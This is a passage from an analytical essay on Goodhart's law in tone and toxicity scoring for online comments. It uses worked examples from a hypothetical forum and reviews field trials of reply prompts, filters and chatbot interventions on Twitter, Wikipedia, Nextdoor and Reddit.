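2. Courtesy contributes 1 to the variance of the score and disagreement contributes k², for a total of 1 + k².
3. The gain in value per point of score is therefore (1 − k)/(1 + k²).

| Penalty k | Gain in value per point of score | Courtesy in the top 5% | Disagreement in the top 5% | Total value in the top 5% |
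|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.84 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.46 | −1.46 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | 1.14 | −1.72 | −0.57 |

With a penalty of 1, promoting the top 5% is no better than promoting comments at random. With a penalty of 1.5, it is worse than random, and stricter selection makes it worse still. This harm occurs even without heavy tails or extreme scores, and it starts with the mildest selection.

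Readers no longer see some objections near the top, and this loss is also hard to notice. The promoted comments are more courteous than average in every row, so owners who read them to check for courtesy would conclude that the score works.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give the general formula for a goal and an error that are correlated in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, with heavy tails, selection can do unlimited harm even if the score is right on average at every level of the goal. It is enough that enormous overestimates are more common for worse comments.

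The low politeness ratings for direct questions and insistence on facts suggest that k is above zero for scores of that kind. Owners could estimate k on their own forum by having people rate a sample of comments separately for courtesy and useful disagreement, then checking how the score varies with each.

### Tightening the threshold

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. In one, the score relies on a rule that is roughly right for ordinary cases and increasingly wrong beyond them. Suppose a score counts the courteous phrases in a comment, n, while their benefit to the reader is n − n²/10. With zero, one or two phrases, the benefit is 0, 0.9 or 1.6, so the count seems to be a good measure of benefit. But the benefit peaks at 2.5 with five phrases, then falls to 0 with ten and −2.4 with twelve. A forum that promotes the comments with the highest counts will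 promote ones like the comment with twelve phrases.

In the other, the relationship itself changes from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its makers designed it for. At Weirside, the lowest scores might come mostly from abuse and the middle scores mostly from bluntness. The owners would encounter this change as they raised the threshold.

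Suppose Weirside receives 10,000 comments a month, of which 5% are abusive. Abusive comments average 27 on the civility score and harmless ones 63, both with a standard deviation of 15. The owners begin removing low-scoring comments automatically instead of holding them for a moderator. They start with a threshold of 20 and raise it in steps.

| Threshold | Abusive comments removed | Harmless comments removed | Harmless share of removals |
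|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 290 | 132 | 31% |
| 40 | 403 | 595 | 60% |
| 50 | 469 | 1,834 | 80% |

From a threshold of about 27 onwards, each further point removes more harmless comments than abusive ones. Total harmless removals don't overtake total abusive removals until just over 36, because the totals include the earlier steps, which removed more abusive comments than harmless ones. Raising the threshold from 30 to 40 removes another 113 abusive comments and 463 harmless ones.

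The turning point depends on the base rate, the share of comments that are abusive. If only 1% of Weirside's comments were abusive, a threshold of 30 would remove 58 abusive comments and 138 harmless ones. The software would be no less accurate, but there would be far fewer abusive comments to find.

The same arithmetic applies to real software. At the error rates the 2025 audit found for news comments, Perspective flags more harmless comments than toxic ones when toxic comments make up less than about 4% of the total. A threshold that works on one site may therefore fail on a more peaceful one. Perspective came with guidance on thresholds, but according to Hartmann and colleagues it had been validated only for particular collections and tasks.

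Removing comments by score can be acceptable even when most of those removed are harmless. If a moderator reads every held comment within the hour, a false alarm briefly delays a comment, and a forum worried about threats might accept ten such delays to catch one threat. Automatic removal is harder to justify, especially because the mistakes can disproportionately affect some groups, such as speakers of certain dialects.

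### What happened when researchers ranked or hid posts by tone

In a Jigsaw experiment, 460 American news readers looked at mock-ups of comment sections under a political opinion piece and an article about dining. The researchers reordered the comments to favour qualities such as constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Under the political piece, moving constructive or curious comments up made the section seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The results differed considerably between the two articles, and participants were judging mock-ups rather than taking part in a discussion.

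Field experiments with browser extensions come closer to real use. The extension changes what a participant sees on a social media site, but the people who wrote the posts don't know about it, so they have no reason to write differently. This separates the effects of selection from those of gaming.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 American desktop users. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two of the methods used Perspective and only reordered posts and comments. One moved items up if they scored well on "bridging" attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also moved items down for attributes such as insults and moral outrage. Jigsaw partly funded these two groups.

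The researchers judged the methods by surveys rather than by the tone of the reordered feeds. The method that promoted bridging items and demoted negative ones reduced affective polarisation (people's hostility towards the other party relative to their own) by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting bridging items alone had no statistically significant effect, but the difference between the two methods wasn't significant either. Across all five methods, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That benefit is small, but the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth, and a ranking method can run indefinitely.

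The side effects were mild. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the sites overall, mainly because of two methods that didn't use Perspective. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

Tone scores had no special advantage, however. Adding posts from reliable and politically varied news outlets reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an earlier experiment that changed the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. According to Stray and colleagues, lowering the rank of content likely to polarise people shrank the same gap by 2.1 points after ten days.

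Hiding posts is a stronger intervention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension filtered what about half of them saw, hiding any post, comment or reply that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model. This hid 7% of the content they would have seen. Their own posts and comments, which the extension did not filter, became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. They didn't know that the extension was filtering for toxicity, so they were probably not trying to improve a score. This is some of the best evidence that selecting by tone can improve how people treat each other, although the improvement was itself measured with a toxicity score.

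Participants also spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and more time on other sites. People can be drawn to things they dislike, so the drop doesn't show that they missed the hidden posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Profane posts, which a single toxicity threshold also hides, showed no such difference, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions.

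In a later experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) spent six weeks hiding posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. They asked participants about symptoms of anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts made these symptoms worse by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of content at random in a comparison group had no effect, so the disruption to the feed can't explain the result.

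The filter may have increased loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning came from the participant's own side. The filter seems to have removed social contact along with the hostility, much as selecting by score in the courtesy example removes useful disagreement. The result is based on 664 desktop users, fewer than half of those who enrolled, although the treatment didn't affect who dropped out.

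The filter cut the toxic share of what participants saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. Reordering posts, the milder intervention, had left well-being unchanged in the other study. This suggests that milder pressure is safer, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

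### How far to push

If Weirside faces a weak Goodhart effect, stricter selection wastes effort, and the owners can stop wherever it is convenient. If the effect is strong, they may need to return to a looser setting. They can't use the tone score to determine which effect they face, because the average score of the selected comments rises in both cases.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the goal. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI systems should limit optimisation on principle. The owners of a town forum have an easier problem, because they can reverse a bad threshold the next day and ask people to read the comments it affected.

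The most informative comments to read are those scoring between the old and new thresholds. If Weirside raises its threshold from 30 to 40, about 60% of all the comments it now removes are harmless, but among the newly removed comments the figure is 80%. Raising the threshold in small steps also limits the damage if the relationship between score and goal changes at some point.

When choosing comments to promote, the owners can use the score to rule out poor comments and then pick at random from the rest. In the example with the greeting-card verses, the ten highest-scoring comments averaged 0 on the goal, while ten drawn at random from the top 500 would average 1.44. This wouldn't help if the penalty for disagreement were greater than 1, because the top 500 would then be worse than the forum as a whole.

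## How writers respond when told their score

When Weirside shows members their scores, their comments begin to change. A member who sees a 35 beside a draft might calm down and rethink the reply, or might just swap a few words until the score reaches 70. The score ends up the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the member has reconsidered how to treat the other person.

### What a prompt acts on

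Before members see a score, their attitude to the person they are answering affects their wording, and the wording determines the score. This causal chain makes the score informative about civility. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the chain. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions of it.

The crudest intervention changes the number directly. Their example is a teacher who alters grades without teaching the students anything more. Weirside's owners would do the same if they added ten points to every score.

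An intervention can also raise the score without changing members' attitudes, if they soften their words only because the software prompts them to.

Or it can change something that affects both attitude and wording, such as anger. A ten-minute wait before posting might let angry members cool off, so that they think better of the other person and write more gently. Civility then improves along with the score. But the score becomes less useful for telling members apart, because once nobody is angry, the remaining differences in score depend more on vocabulary and habit.

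Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments at Weirside come from members who feel contempt for the person they are answering. Of those 200, 160 are harshly worded, as are 80 of the other 800. About one in 20 mild comments (40 of 760) therefore comes from a contemptuous member. Weirside then introduces a prompt, and half of the harsh writers in each group soften their wording without changing their attitude. Harsh comments fall from 240 to 120, but 200 comments still come from contemptuous members. Of those, 120 are now mild, so about one in seven mild comments (120 of 880) comes from a contemptuous member.

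The prompt may still have been worthwhile. People on the forum read fewer insults, and its owners can reasonably care more about how members treat each other than about what they privately feel. But the owners can no longer infer as much about a member's feelings from a mild comment, and they would be wrong to assume that contempt halved because harsh comments did.

A real prompt could work by changing people's wording or by reducing their anger. The interruption might let them cool off, and they also learn that software has flagged their words.

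### Twitter's trial

The largest test of such a prompt took place on Twitter in 2021. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly divided 219,052 users into two groups of almost equal size and followed them for six weeks. Users in the treatment group saw a prompt to reconsider when they tried to send a reply in English that Twitter's classifier flagged as offensive. They could send the reply anyway, edit it or cancel it. The control group saw no prompt. Almost everyone in both groups drafted at least one such reply during the trial.

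Users sent 69% of the prompted tweets unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised tweets from the first week with the originals and judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. Of the equally offensive tweets, 23 had no meaningful change. Users disguised an offensive word in 18, abbreviated one in 9 and replaced one attack with another in 9. (These add up to 59, one short of the published total.) All three coders chose the same category for only 69 of the 100 tweets.

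Overall, the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with an average of 5.80 per user compared with 6.20. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompts didn't noticeably discourage people from talking, since the treatment group sent slightly more replies in total, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

A 6.4% reduction is small for any one user, but it amounts to roughly 44,000 fewer offensive replies over six weeks in the treatment group alone. A prompt also takes few resources to run and leaves the final decision to the writer.

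### How much of the fall was disguise

The same classifier selected which tweets to interrupt and counted the offensive replies. A tweet with a disguised word could therefore count as an improvement if the classifier missed the word, even though a human reader would recognise it.

The published figures give a rough upper limit on this effect. The treatment group received 212,848 prompts, or 1.94 per user. They revised 22% of the prompted tweets, and 18% of the sampled revisions disguised a word. Disguised revisions therefore made up about 4% of prompted tweets, or 0.08 per user. The fall to be explained is 0.40 replies per user, so these revisions could account for about a fifth of it if all of them got past the classifier. Including abbreviated words raises the limit to just under 30%.

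The sample of 100 is small, so the true share of disguises could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Even at 27%, disguise after a prompt would explain less than a third of the fall. Cancelled tweets averaged 0.17 per user and less offensive revisions 0.16, so these more welcome responses could explain much more of it. These figures are also upper limits, because someone who cancels a tweet may send a similar one a minute later, and a revised tweet can be milder but still offensive.

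Someone who has learned which words trigger the prompt can also disguise them in the first draft and never see a prompt again. This calculation misses such tweets because they would reduce the measured number of offensive replies without appearing among the revisions. Katsaros and colleagues could have estimated their number by asking people to rate a random sample of replies from both groups, but they report no such comparison.

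Outside annotators rated 1,113 revised tweets without seeing the originals, and a majority considered 34% of them not offensive. This supports the estimate that about a third of revisions were real improvements. But some of those tweets may have been harmless from the start, because the classifier also makes mistakes when deciding whom to prompt.

### Signs of a change beyond the wording

The prompt appears to have affected later replies as well as the tweet in front of the writer. In the treatment group, 4.3% fewer people than in the control group drafted a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer drafted a fifth. The paper's discussion section gives 20% for the fifth, but the underlying counts of 8,232 and 9,450 people work out to 12.9%. All these figures include drafts that the writer later cancelled, so the difference comes from what people wrote before any new prompt appeared.

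In its 2022 summary of the trial, Twitter called this a "broader and sustained change in user behavior". Six weeks is a short time to establish that, and the effect seems to have weakened during the trial. After drafting one offensive reply, people in the treatment group were 4.3% less likely than those in the control group to draft another, but after drafting four, they were only 1.6% less likely to draft a fifth. Perhaps the prompt lost its effect with repetition, or perhaps people who drafted that many offensive replies were harder to influence. Users did become more likely to send a tweet unchanged each time they saw the prompt.

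People who received five or more prompts cancelled 11% of the tweets that triggered their first prompt, the same share as people who received only one. Habitual offenders may therefore be more willing to reconsider than moderators tend to assume, at least at the first prompt.

The fall in later drafts still depends on the classifier, so people who had learned to disguise words from the start could have contributed to it. Katsaros and colleagues found more convincing evidence in replies from users outside the trial, who had received no prompts from it and so had no new reason to disguise their words. On average, 2.9% of replies to the treatment group's prompted tweets were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group. This is a relative fall of 5.8%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

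The result suggests that some conversations became less hostile, though it doesn't show why. If the treatment group had merely respelled the same insults, other people would probably have understood them and answered as angrily as before. Users may have written more considerate replies, or they may have cancelled the tweets most likely to start a fight, leaving milder ones for others to answer.

Katsaros and colleagues expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because reflecting before posting would leave them with fewer hasty ones to regret. But users deleted an average of about 18 tweets each, whether or not they were prompted.

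The trial therefore gives good evidence that a prompt can reduce abuse a little, but much weaker evidence about attitudes, which nobody measured. Most of the measured fall probably came from people cancelling or toning down tweets, but how much came from people learning to avoid the classifier is unknown.

### When the system may reject the comment

A writer on Twitter could ignore the prompt and send the tweet. OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, tested a prompt that writers could also ignore, but the system might then reject their comment. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes the trial, which began in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports, with about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. When OpenWeb's software, which used Perspective's toxicity scores among other things, flagged a comment that might break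 the rules, half of the users received a message asking them to look at it again.

| Response to the prompt | Twitter | OpenWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69% | 36% |
| Edited | 22% | 34% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% |
| Submitted again by another route | Not reported | 18% |

More people edited their comments on OpenWeb than on Twitter, but nearly one in five tested the system by resubmitting the comment by another route. The threat of rejection may explain both the additional editing and the resubmissions, although the trials also differed in site, users and messages. OpenWeb gave people only one chance to edit each comment, to discourage them from gaming the system.

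Of the edited comments, 54% escaped automatic rejection and were either published immediately or sent to a moderator. They made up 18% of all the comments that triggered a message. In one example, a person replaced "crap" with "stuff" in a complaint about Chinese goods. Another deleted an abusive abbreviation from a comment about Barack Obama but still called him a liar. A third discarded a string of insults and wrote a new comment telling its target that they were headed to hell. Simon says that researchers sorted hundreds of edits into seven types, including attempts to trick the software, but doesn't give the share of each type.

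OpenWeb reports that users who received the messages had 2% to 4% more of their comments approved than the control group and were slightly more likely to return to the site. If the second result is right, the messages didn't drive people away. But OpenWeb was evaluating its own product, gave no margins of error, and kept adjusting the messages according to how users responded. The approval rate has the same weakness as Twitter's count, because the system that triggered the messages also helped decide which comments to approve.

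Wikipedia's Tone Check avoids this problem by adding a measure that its software doesn't control. The tool prompts newcomers about promotional wording in articles, so its results may not apply to rudeness. A trial began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. In the first two weeks, writers dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of the published edits where prompts appeared, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025).

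The foundation also counted how often other editors undid an edit within 48 hours. They undid edits that triggered the tool 5.3% less often on desktop computers and 19% less often on mobile devices than comparable edits in the control group. When the writer had revised the text in response, the rate was almost half that of the control group, but people who accept advice may also be more careful in other ways. Only 125 published edits had triggered a prompt by then, too few for firm conclusions.

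Under the trial plan, the Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025), the foundation would pause the tool's expansion and read the rejected edits for an explanation if more text passed the software's test but other editors undid more of it. That result would be a clear sign of Goodhart's law, and neither Twitter's nor OpenWeb's main measure could have revealed it. After the trial, the foundation planned to turn the tool on by default for newcomers on the three Wikipedias in March 2026.

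### If nobody tells the writer

Weirside could avoid teaching people to write for the software by hiding low-scoring comments without telling anyone. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) tested this on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. The first trial hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which reduced how often participants saw offensive comments by 12%. The second hid posts and comments from the newsfeed if they scored at least 0.7 on Perspective, which reduced how often participants saw offensive posts by 95%.

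Neither trial found a significant change in how much participants wrote or how many offensive posts and comments they created. Grüning and Katsaros argue that writers need to know the platform has acted. They cite a study of Facebook in which removing a comment and notifying its author made them less likely to post similar comments later. Hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect.

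The explanation is plausible, but the Nextdoor trials don't test it, because no group of writers received a notice. The trials also had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, participants created an average of 0.002 offensive comments, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of that size would be 0.001 comments, or half the average. The result doesn't contradict the earlier browser-extension experiment, in which people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were 25% to 30% less toxic.

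Silent hiding did let Nextdoor's owners make abuse less visible without losing users, since people visited the site as often as before and read as much.

### Competing for bad scores

Twitter's prompt described the problem in words, but Weirside shows a number, which makes it easier to experiment. Suppose that rephrasing a comment without making it any more civil changes its score at random, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A member who tries five versions and keeps the highest-scoring one gains 7 points on average, and one who tries 20 gains 11. The member doesn't need to know how the software works, because they can compare the scores.

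Some members might also aim for the worst score. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, held design workshops with 18 people, including five moderators of large online communities. They designed an imaginary phone keyboard that would warn people about toxic messages as they typed. Moderators expected some users to turn a toxicity percentage into a contest, and one imagined them sharing screenshots of their worst results. Another thought that people who wanted to be hateful could take a high score as validation that they had succeeded.

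These are predictions about a product that didn't exist, so they can't show how common such contests would be. In Twitter's sample, only three of 100 revisions made the tweet more offensive, but users there had no score to compete over. The moderators' concern is still a reason not to display exact scores, especially in public. Warner and colleagues suggest a simple warning instead, perhaps one that calls a message "inappropriate" rather than "toxic".

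The participants expected users to react in different ways. Some people don't realise that a phrase is hurtful and would welcome an explanation. Others write in anger and regret it later, and a pause could help them too. The participants had much less hope of influencing people who take part in organised abuse. One researcher in the workshops said that the tool might stop people from sending hateful messages without making them "believe differently".

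A warning can also change how the recipient understands a message. If both people know that the keyboard warns about toxic wording, the recipient may conclude that the sender saw the warning and meant to hurt them. Without the warning, the recipient might have thought the insult was careless.

Prompts also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Warner and colleagues warn that members of marginalised groups may change how they speak to suit software that misjudges them. At Weirside, someone who writes in a dialect that the software often flags might switch to more standard English to avoid false warnings. The average score would rise, and the owners could mistake this for an improvement in civility.

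### Talking to the writer instead

If changing the wording doesn't change people's attitudes, a forum could try discussing them directly. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried this with AI chatbots in seven Reddit communities whose moderators had agreed to take part. They invited people whose comments had been removed from the community and had scored high for toxicity on Perspective. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to join without payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to either talk to a chatbot or be in a control group.

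In the first wave, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. The chatbots then explained the problem, told a story to illustrate it or referred to the community's rules, depending on the group. Many users found this condescending. In the second wave, the chatbots were more casual and began with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had done anything online that they weren't proud of.

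The second approach led to better conversations. People reflected on their behaviour in 34% of conversations, up from 12%, and were hostile towards the chatbot in 11%, down from 29%. Some users expressed remorse or asked for advice. Others defended themselves, often because they felt the other person had deserved it. But fewer people accepted the broader invitation, about 9% compared with 20% in the first wave.

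Foote and colleagues then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. The chatbots had no significant effect on average toxicity, the share of toxic comments or how much people wrote. They also had no significant effect on whether moderators removed another comment, a measure that doesn't rely entirely on Perspective's scores. In the second wave, the researchers also checked whether Reddit had suspended the accounts and found no difference.

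Remorse in a chat is an unreliable proxy for better behaviour. People may have expressed it only to please the chatbot or the researchers, or they may have meant it and then lost their temper again. Many already knew that their comments were toxic, so they learned little from having the problem explained. People whose earlier comments were more toxic were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the most thoughtful conversations may have been with people who rarely wrote toxic comments and had little room to improve.

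The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Twitter's reduction of 0.40 offensive replies per user was about 0.02 standard deviations, because some users send far more offensive replies than others. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 30,000 people in each group. The trial had 893 people in total, so the chatbots could have worked as well as Twitter's prompt, or several times better, without producing a significant result.

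## Hostility that keeps to polite wording

Prompts, thresholds and badges respond to wording, so they discourage only hostility that shows in the wording. A Weirside member who wants to drive an opponent off the forum can give up insults and ask the same courteous question every day instead. Economists call it substitution when people move their effort because one activity has become more burdensome or another more rewarding. It doesn't require bad faith, since a well-meaning member may spend ten minutes softening a comment and have no time left to check its figures.

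### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In another example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If those qualities are essential and compete with punctuality for the builder's attention, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no punctuality bonus. The builder enjoys a certain amount of work and is willing to divide that effort as the homeowner prefers, but a bonus would shift all of it to finishing on time.

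On a forum with a tone score, courteous wording is the part that the owners can measure, and the substance of a comment is the part they can't. Suppose a Weirside member decides how much effort to put into substance, s, and tone, t. Substance means reasons, evidence and corrections. The member gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of either, plus a reward of b for each unit of tone. The effort costs (s² + t²)/2 + 0.5st, where the last term makes each task harder the more the member does of the other. The member therefore maximises:

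s + (1 + b)t − (s² + t²)/2 − 0.5st

1. The member adds substance until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when 1 = s + 0.5t.
2. By the same reasoning, the member adds tone until 1 + b = t + 0.5s.
3. Solving the two equations gives t = (2 + 4b)/3 and s = (2 − 2b)/3.

Suppose also that the community values substance three times as much as tone, so that a comment is worth 3s + t to it.

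| Reward for tone (b) | Tone (t) | Substance (s) | Value to the community (3s + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The tone score triples while the comments lose a quarter of their value.

This result depends on the term 0.5st, which makes each extra unit of tone displace half a unit of substance. The community gains 1 from the tone but loses 1.5 from the displaced substance. Without the term, the member would supply one unit of substance whatever the reward, and the value would rise from 4 to 5 as b went from 0 to 1. If the term were negative, so that careful wording made careful thinking easier, a reward for tone would increase both tone and substance. Even with the original term, the reward would have done some good if the community had valued substance less than twice as much as tone.

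Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, rewarding a measured task does harm if its value is less than the value of the unmeasured task multiplied by the amount of the unmeasured task displaced. Here, 1 is less than 3 × 0.5. The best reward would then be negative, but if a forum penalised courtesy, members would just add gratuitous swear words, which takes no effort. The sensible reward is therefore zero. This holds even if the measure is perfectly reliable, so a more accurate tone score wouldn't solve Weirside's problem.

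### Do tone and substance compete?

The evidence on how polite tone relates to the quality of discussion is mixed. Papacharissi cites research by Holtgraves in which people who followed the norms of politeness looked for safe topics, hedged their opinions and gave token agreement. Rossini analysed 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news and found that the odds of a comment giving reasons for its opinion were about 61% higher if its tone was uncivil. A filter that removed the uncivil comments would have removed a disproportionate share of the reasoned ones.

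But Papacharissi observed that newsgroup members who focused on making a sound argument were seldom impolite and regarded name-calling as a weakness in an argument. Neither study examined what happens after a forum starts to reward tone. The effect probably differs between writers. Someone who swears out of habit can stop easily, but someone who has to tell a neighbour that their figures are wrong may find no wording that is both clear and pleasant.

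The form of the rule also matters. Many civility rules set a minimum and don't reward exceeding it. If Weirside only required a tone of 0.8, the member in the example would write at exactly that tone, substance would fall from 0.67 to 0.6, and the comment would still be worth 2.6. A minimum of 0.6 wouldn't affect this member at all. Most of the damage in the table comes from rewarding ever more politeness, as Weirside does with its badge. The formula also treats every unit of tone as equally valuable, although the step from abuse to bluntness surely matters more to readers than the step from polite to effusive.

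### Civil POV pushing

Wikipedia has more experience than most communities with people who stay polite while doing harm. Its rules require editors to be civil to each other and articles to take a neutral point of view. Editors call attempts to slant articles "POV pushing". In 2008 the editor Raul654, in *Civil POV pushing*, described people who slant articles for months or years while staying courteous enough to avoid punishment. Their topics included evolution, alternative medicine, global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

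Wikipedia's worst disputes go to its Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteer editors. According to Wikipedia's guide to arbitration, as copied on the mirror site Knowledge (XXG), the arbitrators aren't subject experts, so they judge behaviour and, with minor exceptions, don't rule on disputes about content. An editor who brings a complaint has to point to specific edits, but a long campaign to slant an article may not contain a single edit that looks bad by itself.

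The work of keeping these articles accurate therefore falls to a few knowledgeable editors, who tend to burn out. Raul654 writes that impatient editors get angry, become uncivil and are sanctioned for it, while patient ones become disillusioned and leave the topic or the site. One contributor to the page gave himself as an example of the second kind and blamed the discussion page for the article on potassium dichromate.

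An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could change who remains. If, in each month of a dispute, 5% of the remaining editors defending an article lose their temper and get banned from it, and another 5% give up, about 28% are left after a year and 8% after two. An opponent who enjoys the argument and never swears faces neither risk. In this example, enforcing civility causes only half of the losses, and the other half, from exhaustion, would continue if Wikipedia had no civility rule.

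Raul654's page is also a complaint from one side of these disputes, written by people confident that they were defending the facts. It describes the opponents who remained after years of civility enforcement, when some others had presumably lost their tempers and left. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2005), for instance, describes a 2005 case about global warming in which one editor accused another of slanted editing and personal attacks, and the arbitrators found that the accused had been uncivil. A civility rule can stop an editor whose slant the arbitrators would never have ruled on.

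### What the arbitration cases show

The clearest case of a defender being punished for incivility concerns Wikipedia articles about Jewish-Polish history during the Second World War. *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, in The American Israelite, reports that the Arbitration Committee barred three editors from the topic. Two were accused of skewing the historical record. The third had tried to correct the distortions and was barred for uncivil conduct. This fits the pattern of the impatient defender, but the civility rules didn't protect the two accused editors. All three could appeal after a year. The committee also set a higher standard for restoring removed fringe sources, which addressed part of the content problem without ruling on the history.

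The arbitrators can also punish polite misuse of Wikipedia's procedures. The Signpost, Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, reports that in 2005 the arbitrators declared an editor a "vexatious litigant" after a series of unreasonable requests for comment and arbitration. The editor then had to clear any further request with one of two arbitrators. The arbitrators only had to examine the requests to decide this, not the articles behind them.

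The accusation of civil POV pushing can be unfair. In a case covered by The Signpost (2018), much of the discussion was about whether one editor had been doing it for years, and a commenter called the practice "insidious". Another editor conceded that some of the complaints might have merit but faulted the accusers' case. Several administrators thought the problematic conduct had come from the editor on the other side. Because the charge doesn't require evidence of rude wording, people can easily bring it against any courteous person whose edits they dislike.

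These cases show that polite hostility occurs on Wikipedia, but nobody seems to have counted how often. Cases that reach the arbitrators are a small and unusual selection of disputes. A count would also require someone to decide who was slanting the articles, a judgement the committee avoids. Subject experts could make that judgement by rating edits by a random sample of people active on contentious topics, without being told who had received sanctions. The results would show whether sanctions fall more heavily on the slanted editors or on the impatient ones.

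Editors who contributed to Raul654's page suggested several remedies. One was to restrict people who keep reopening a settled question without new information. Another was to let "lead" editors with expertise direct discussion of an article while others continued to judge conduct. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice that firms assign easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people.

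A third proposal was for a bot to find accounts that had made more than 10% of an article's edits and limit how often they could undo other people's changes there. An account's share of edits would have been a poor proxy for bad faith. The few experts who watch over a disputed article may well make more than 10% of its edits, so the rule would have restricted them along with their opponents.

### Baiting, endless questions and complaints about tone

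One principle suggested on Raul654's page is that civility covers a user's overall behaviour and not just "superficial politeness". The examples of polite incivility include baiting, unrelenting pestering, ill-considered accusations and frivolous use of procedures. Most of these work through repetition or the reaction they provoke, and a score calculated for one comment at a time can't measure either of those.

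Baiting means provoking someone into an outburst. Suppose a Weirside member asks a neighbour, in a thread about parking, "I do hope things are calmer at home this week?" The neighbour, who is going through a divorce that many people in town know about, swears in reply. The question scores 91 and the answer 12, so the software holds the answer for a moderator. After a few such exchanges, the forum's records make the first member look courteous and the neighbour abusive. To see what happened, a moderator would need to read the whole thread, not just the held comment, and perhaps know the town.

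Repeated polite demands for evidence, which internet users often call sealioning, exploit the fact that questions take less work than answers, and every request may deserve a high tone score. If it takes a minute to write "Could you share a source for that?" and 20 minutes to find one, 30 requests take half an hour to write and ten hours to answer.

Such requests are hard to moderate because good discussions also contain them. In one newsgroup that Papacharissi studied, members repeatedly asked for proof and quickly dismissed arguments that lacked it, and this was part of what made the debate worthwhile. The difference is in how the questioner treats an answer. A questioner who reads the source and disputes it is taking part in the discussion, but one who ignores it and asks again next week probably isn't. The suggested Wikipedia rule against reopening settled questions without new information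 uses much the same test, and moderators can apply it without deciding who is right.

A complaint about tone can also be a way to avoid answering. The comment to Dan called a spending plan "a damn disaster" because the flood money was missing. Dan might reply, "I'd be glad to discuss the plan once we can all keep the language civil," which is polite but doesn't address the missing money. He may be sincere, since people dislike being sworn at and have no duty to put up with it. The commenter can find out by asking again without the curse. If Dan still doesn't answer, the language probably wasn't what stopped him.

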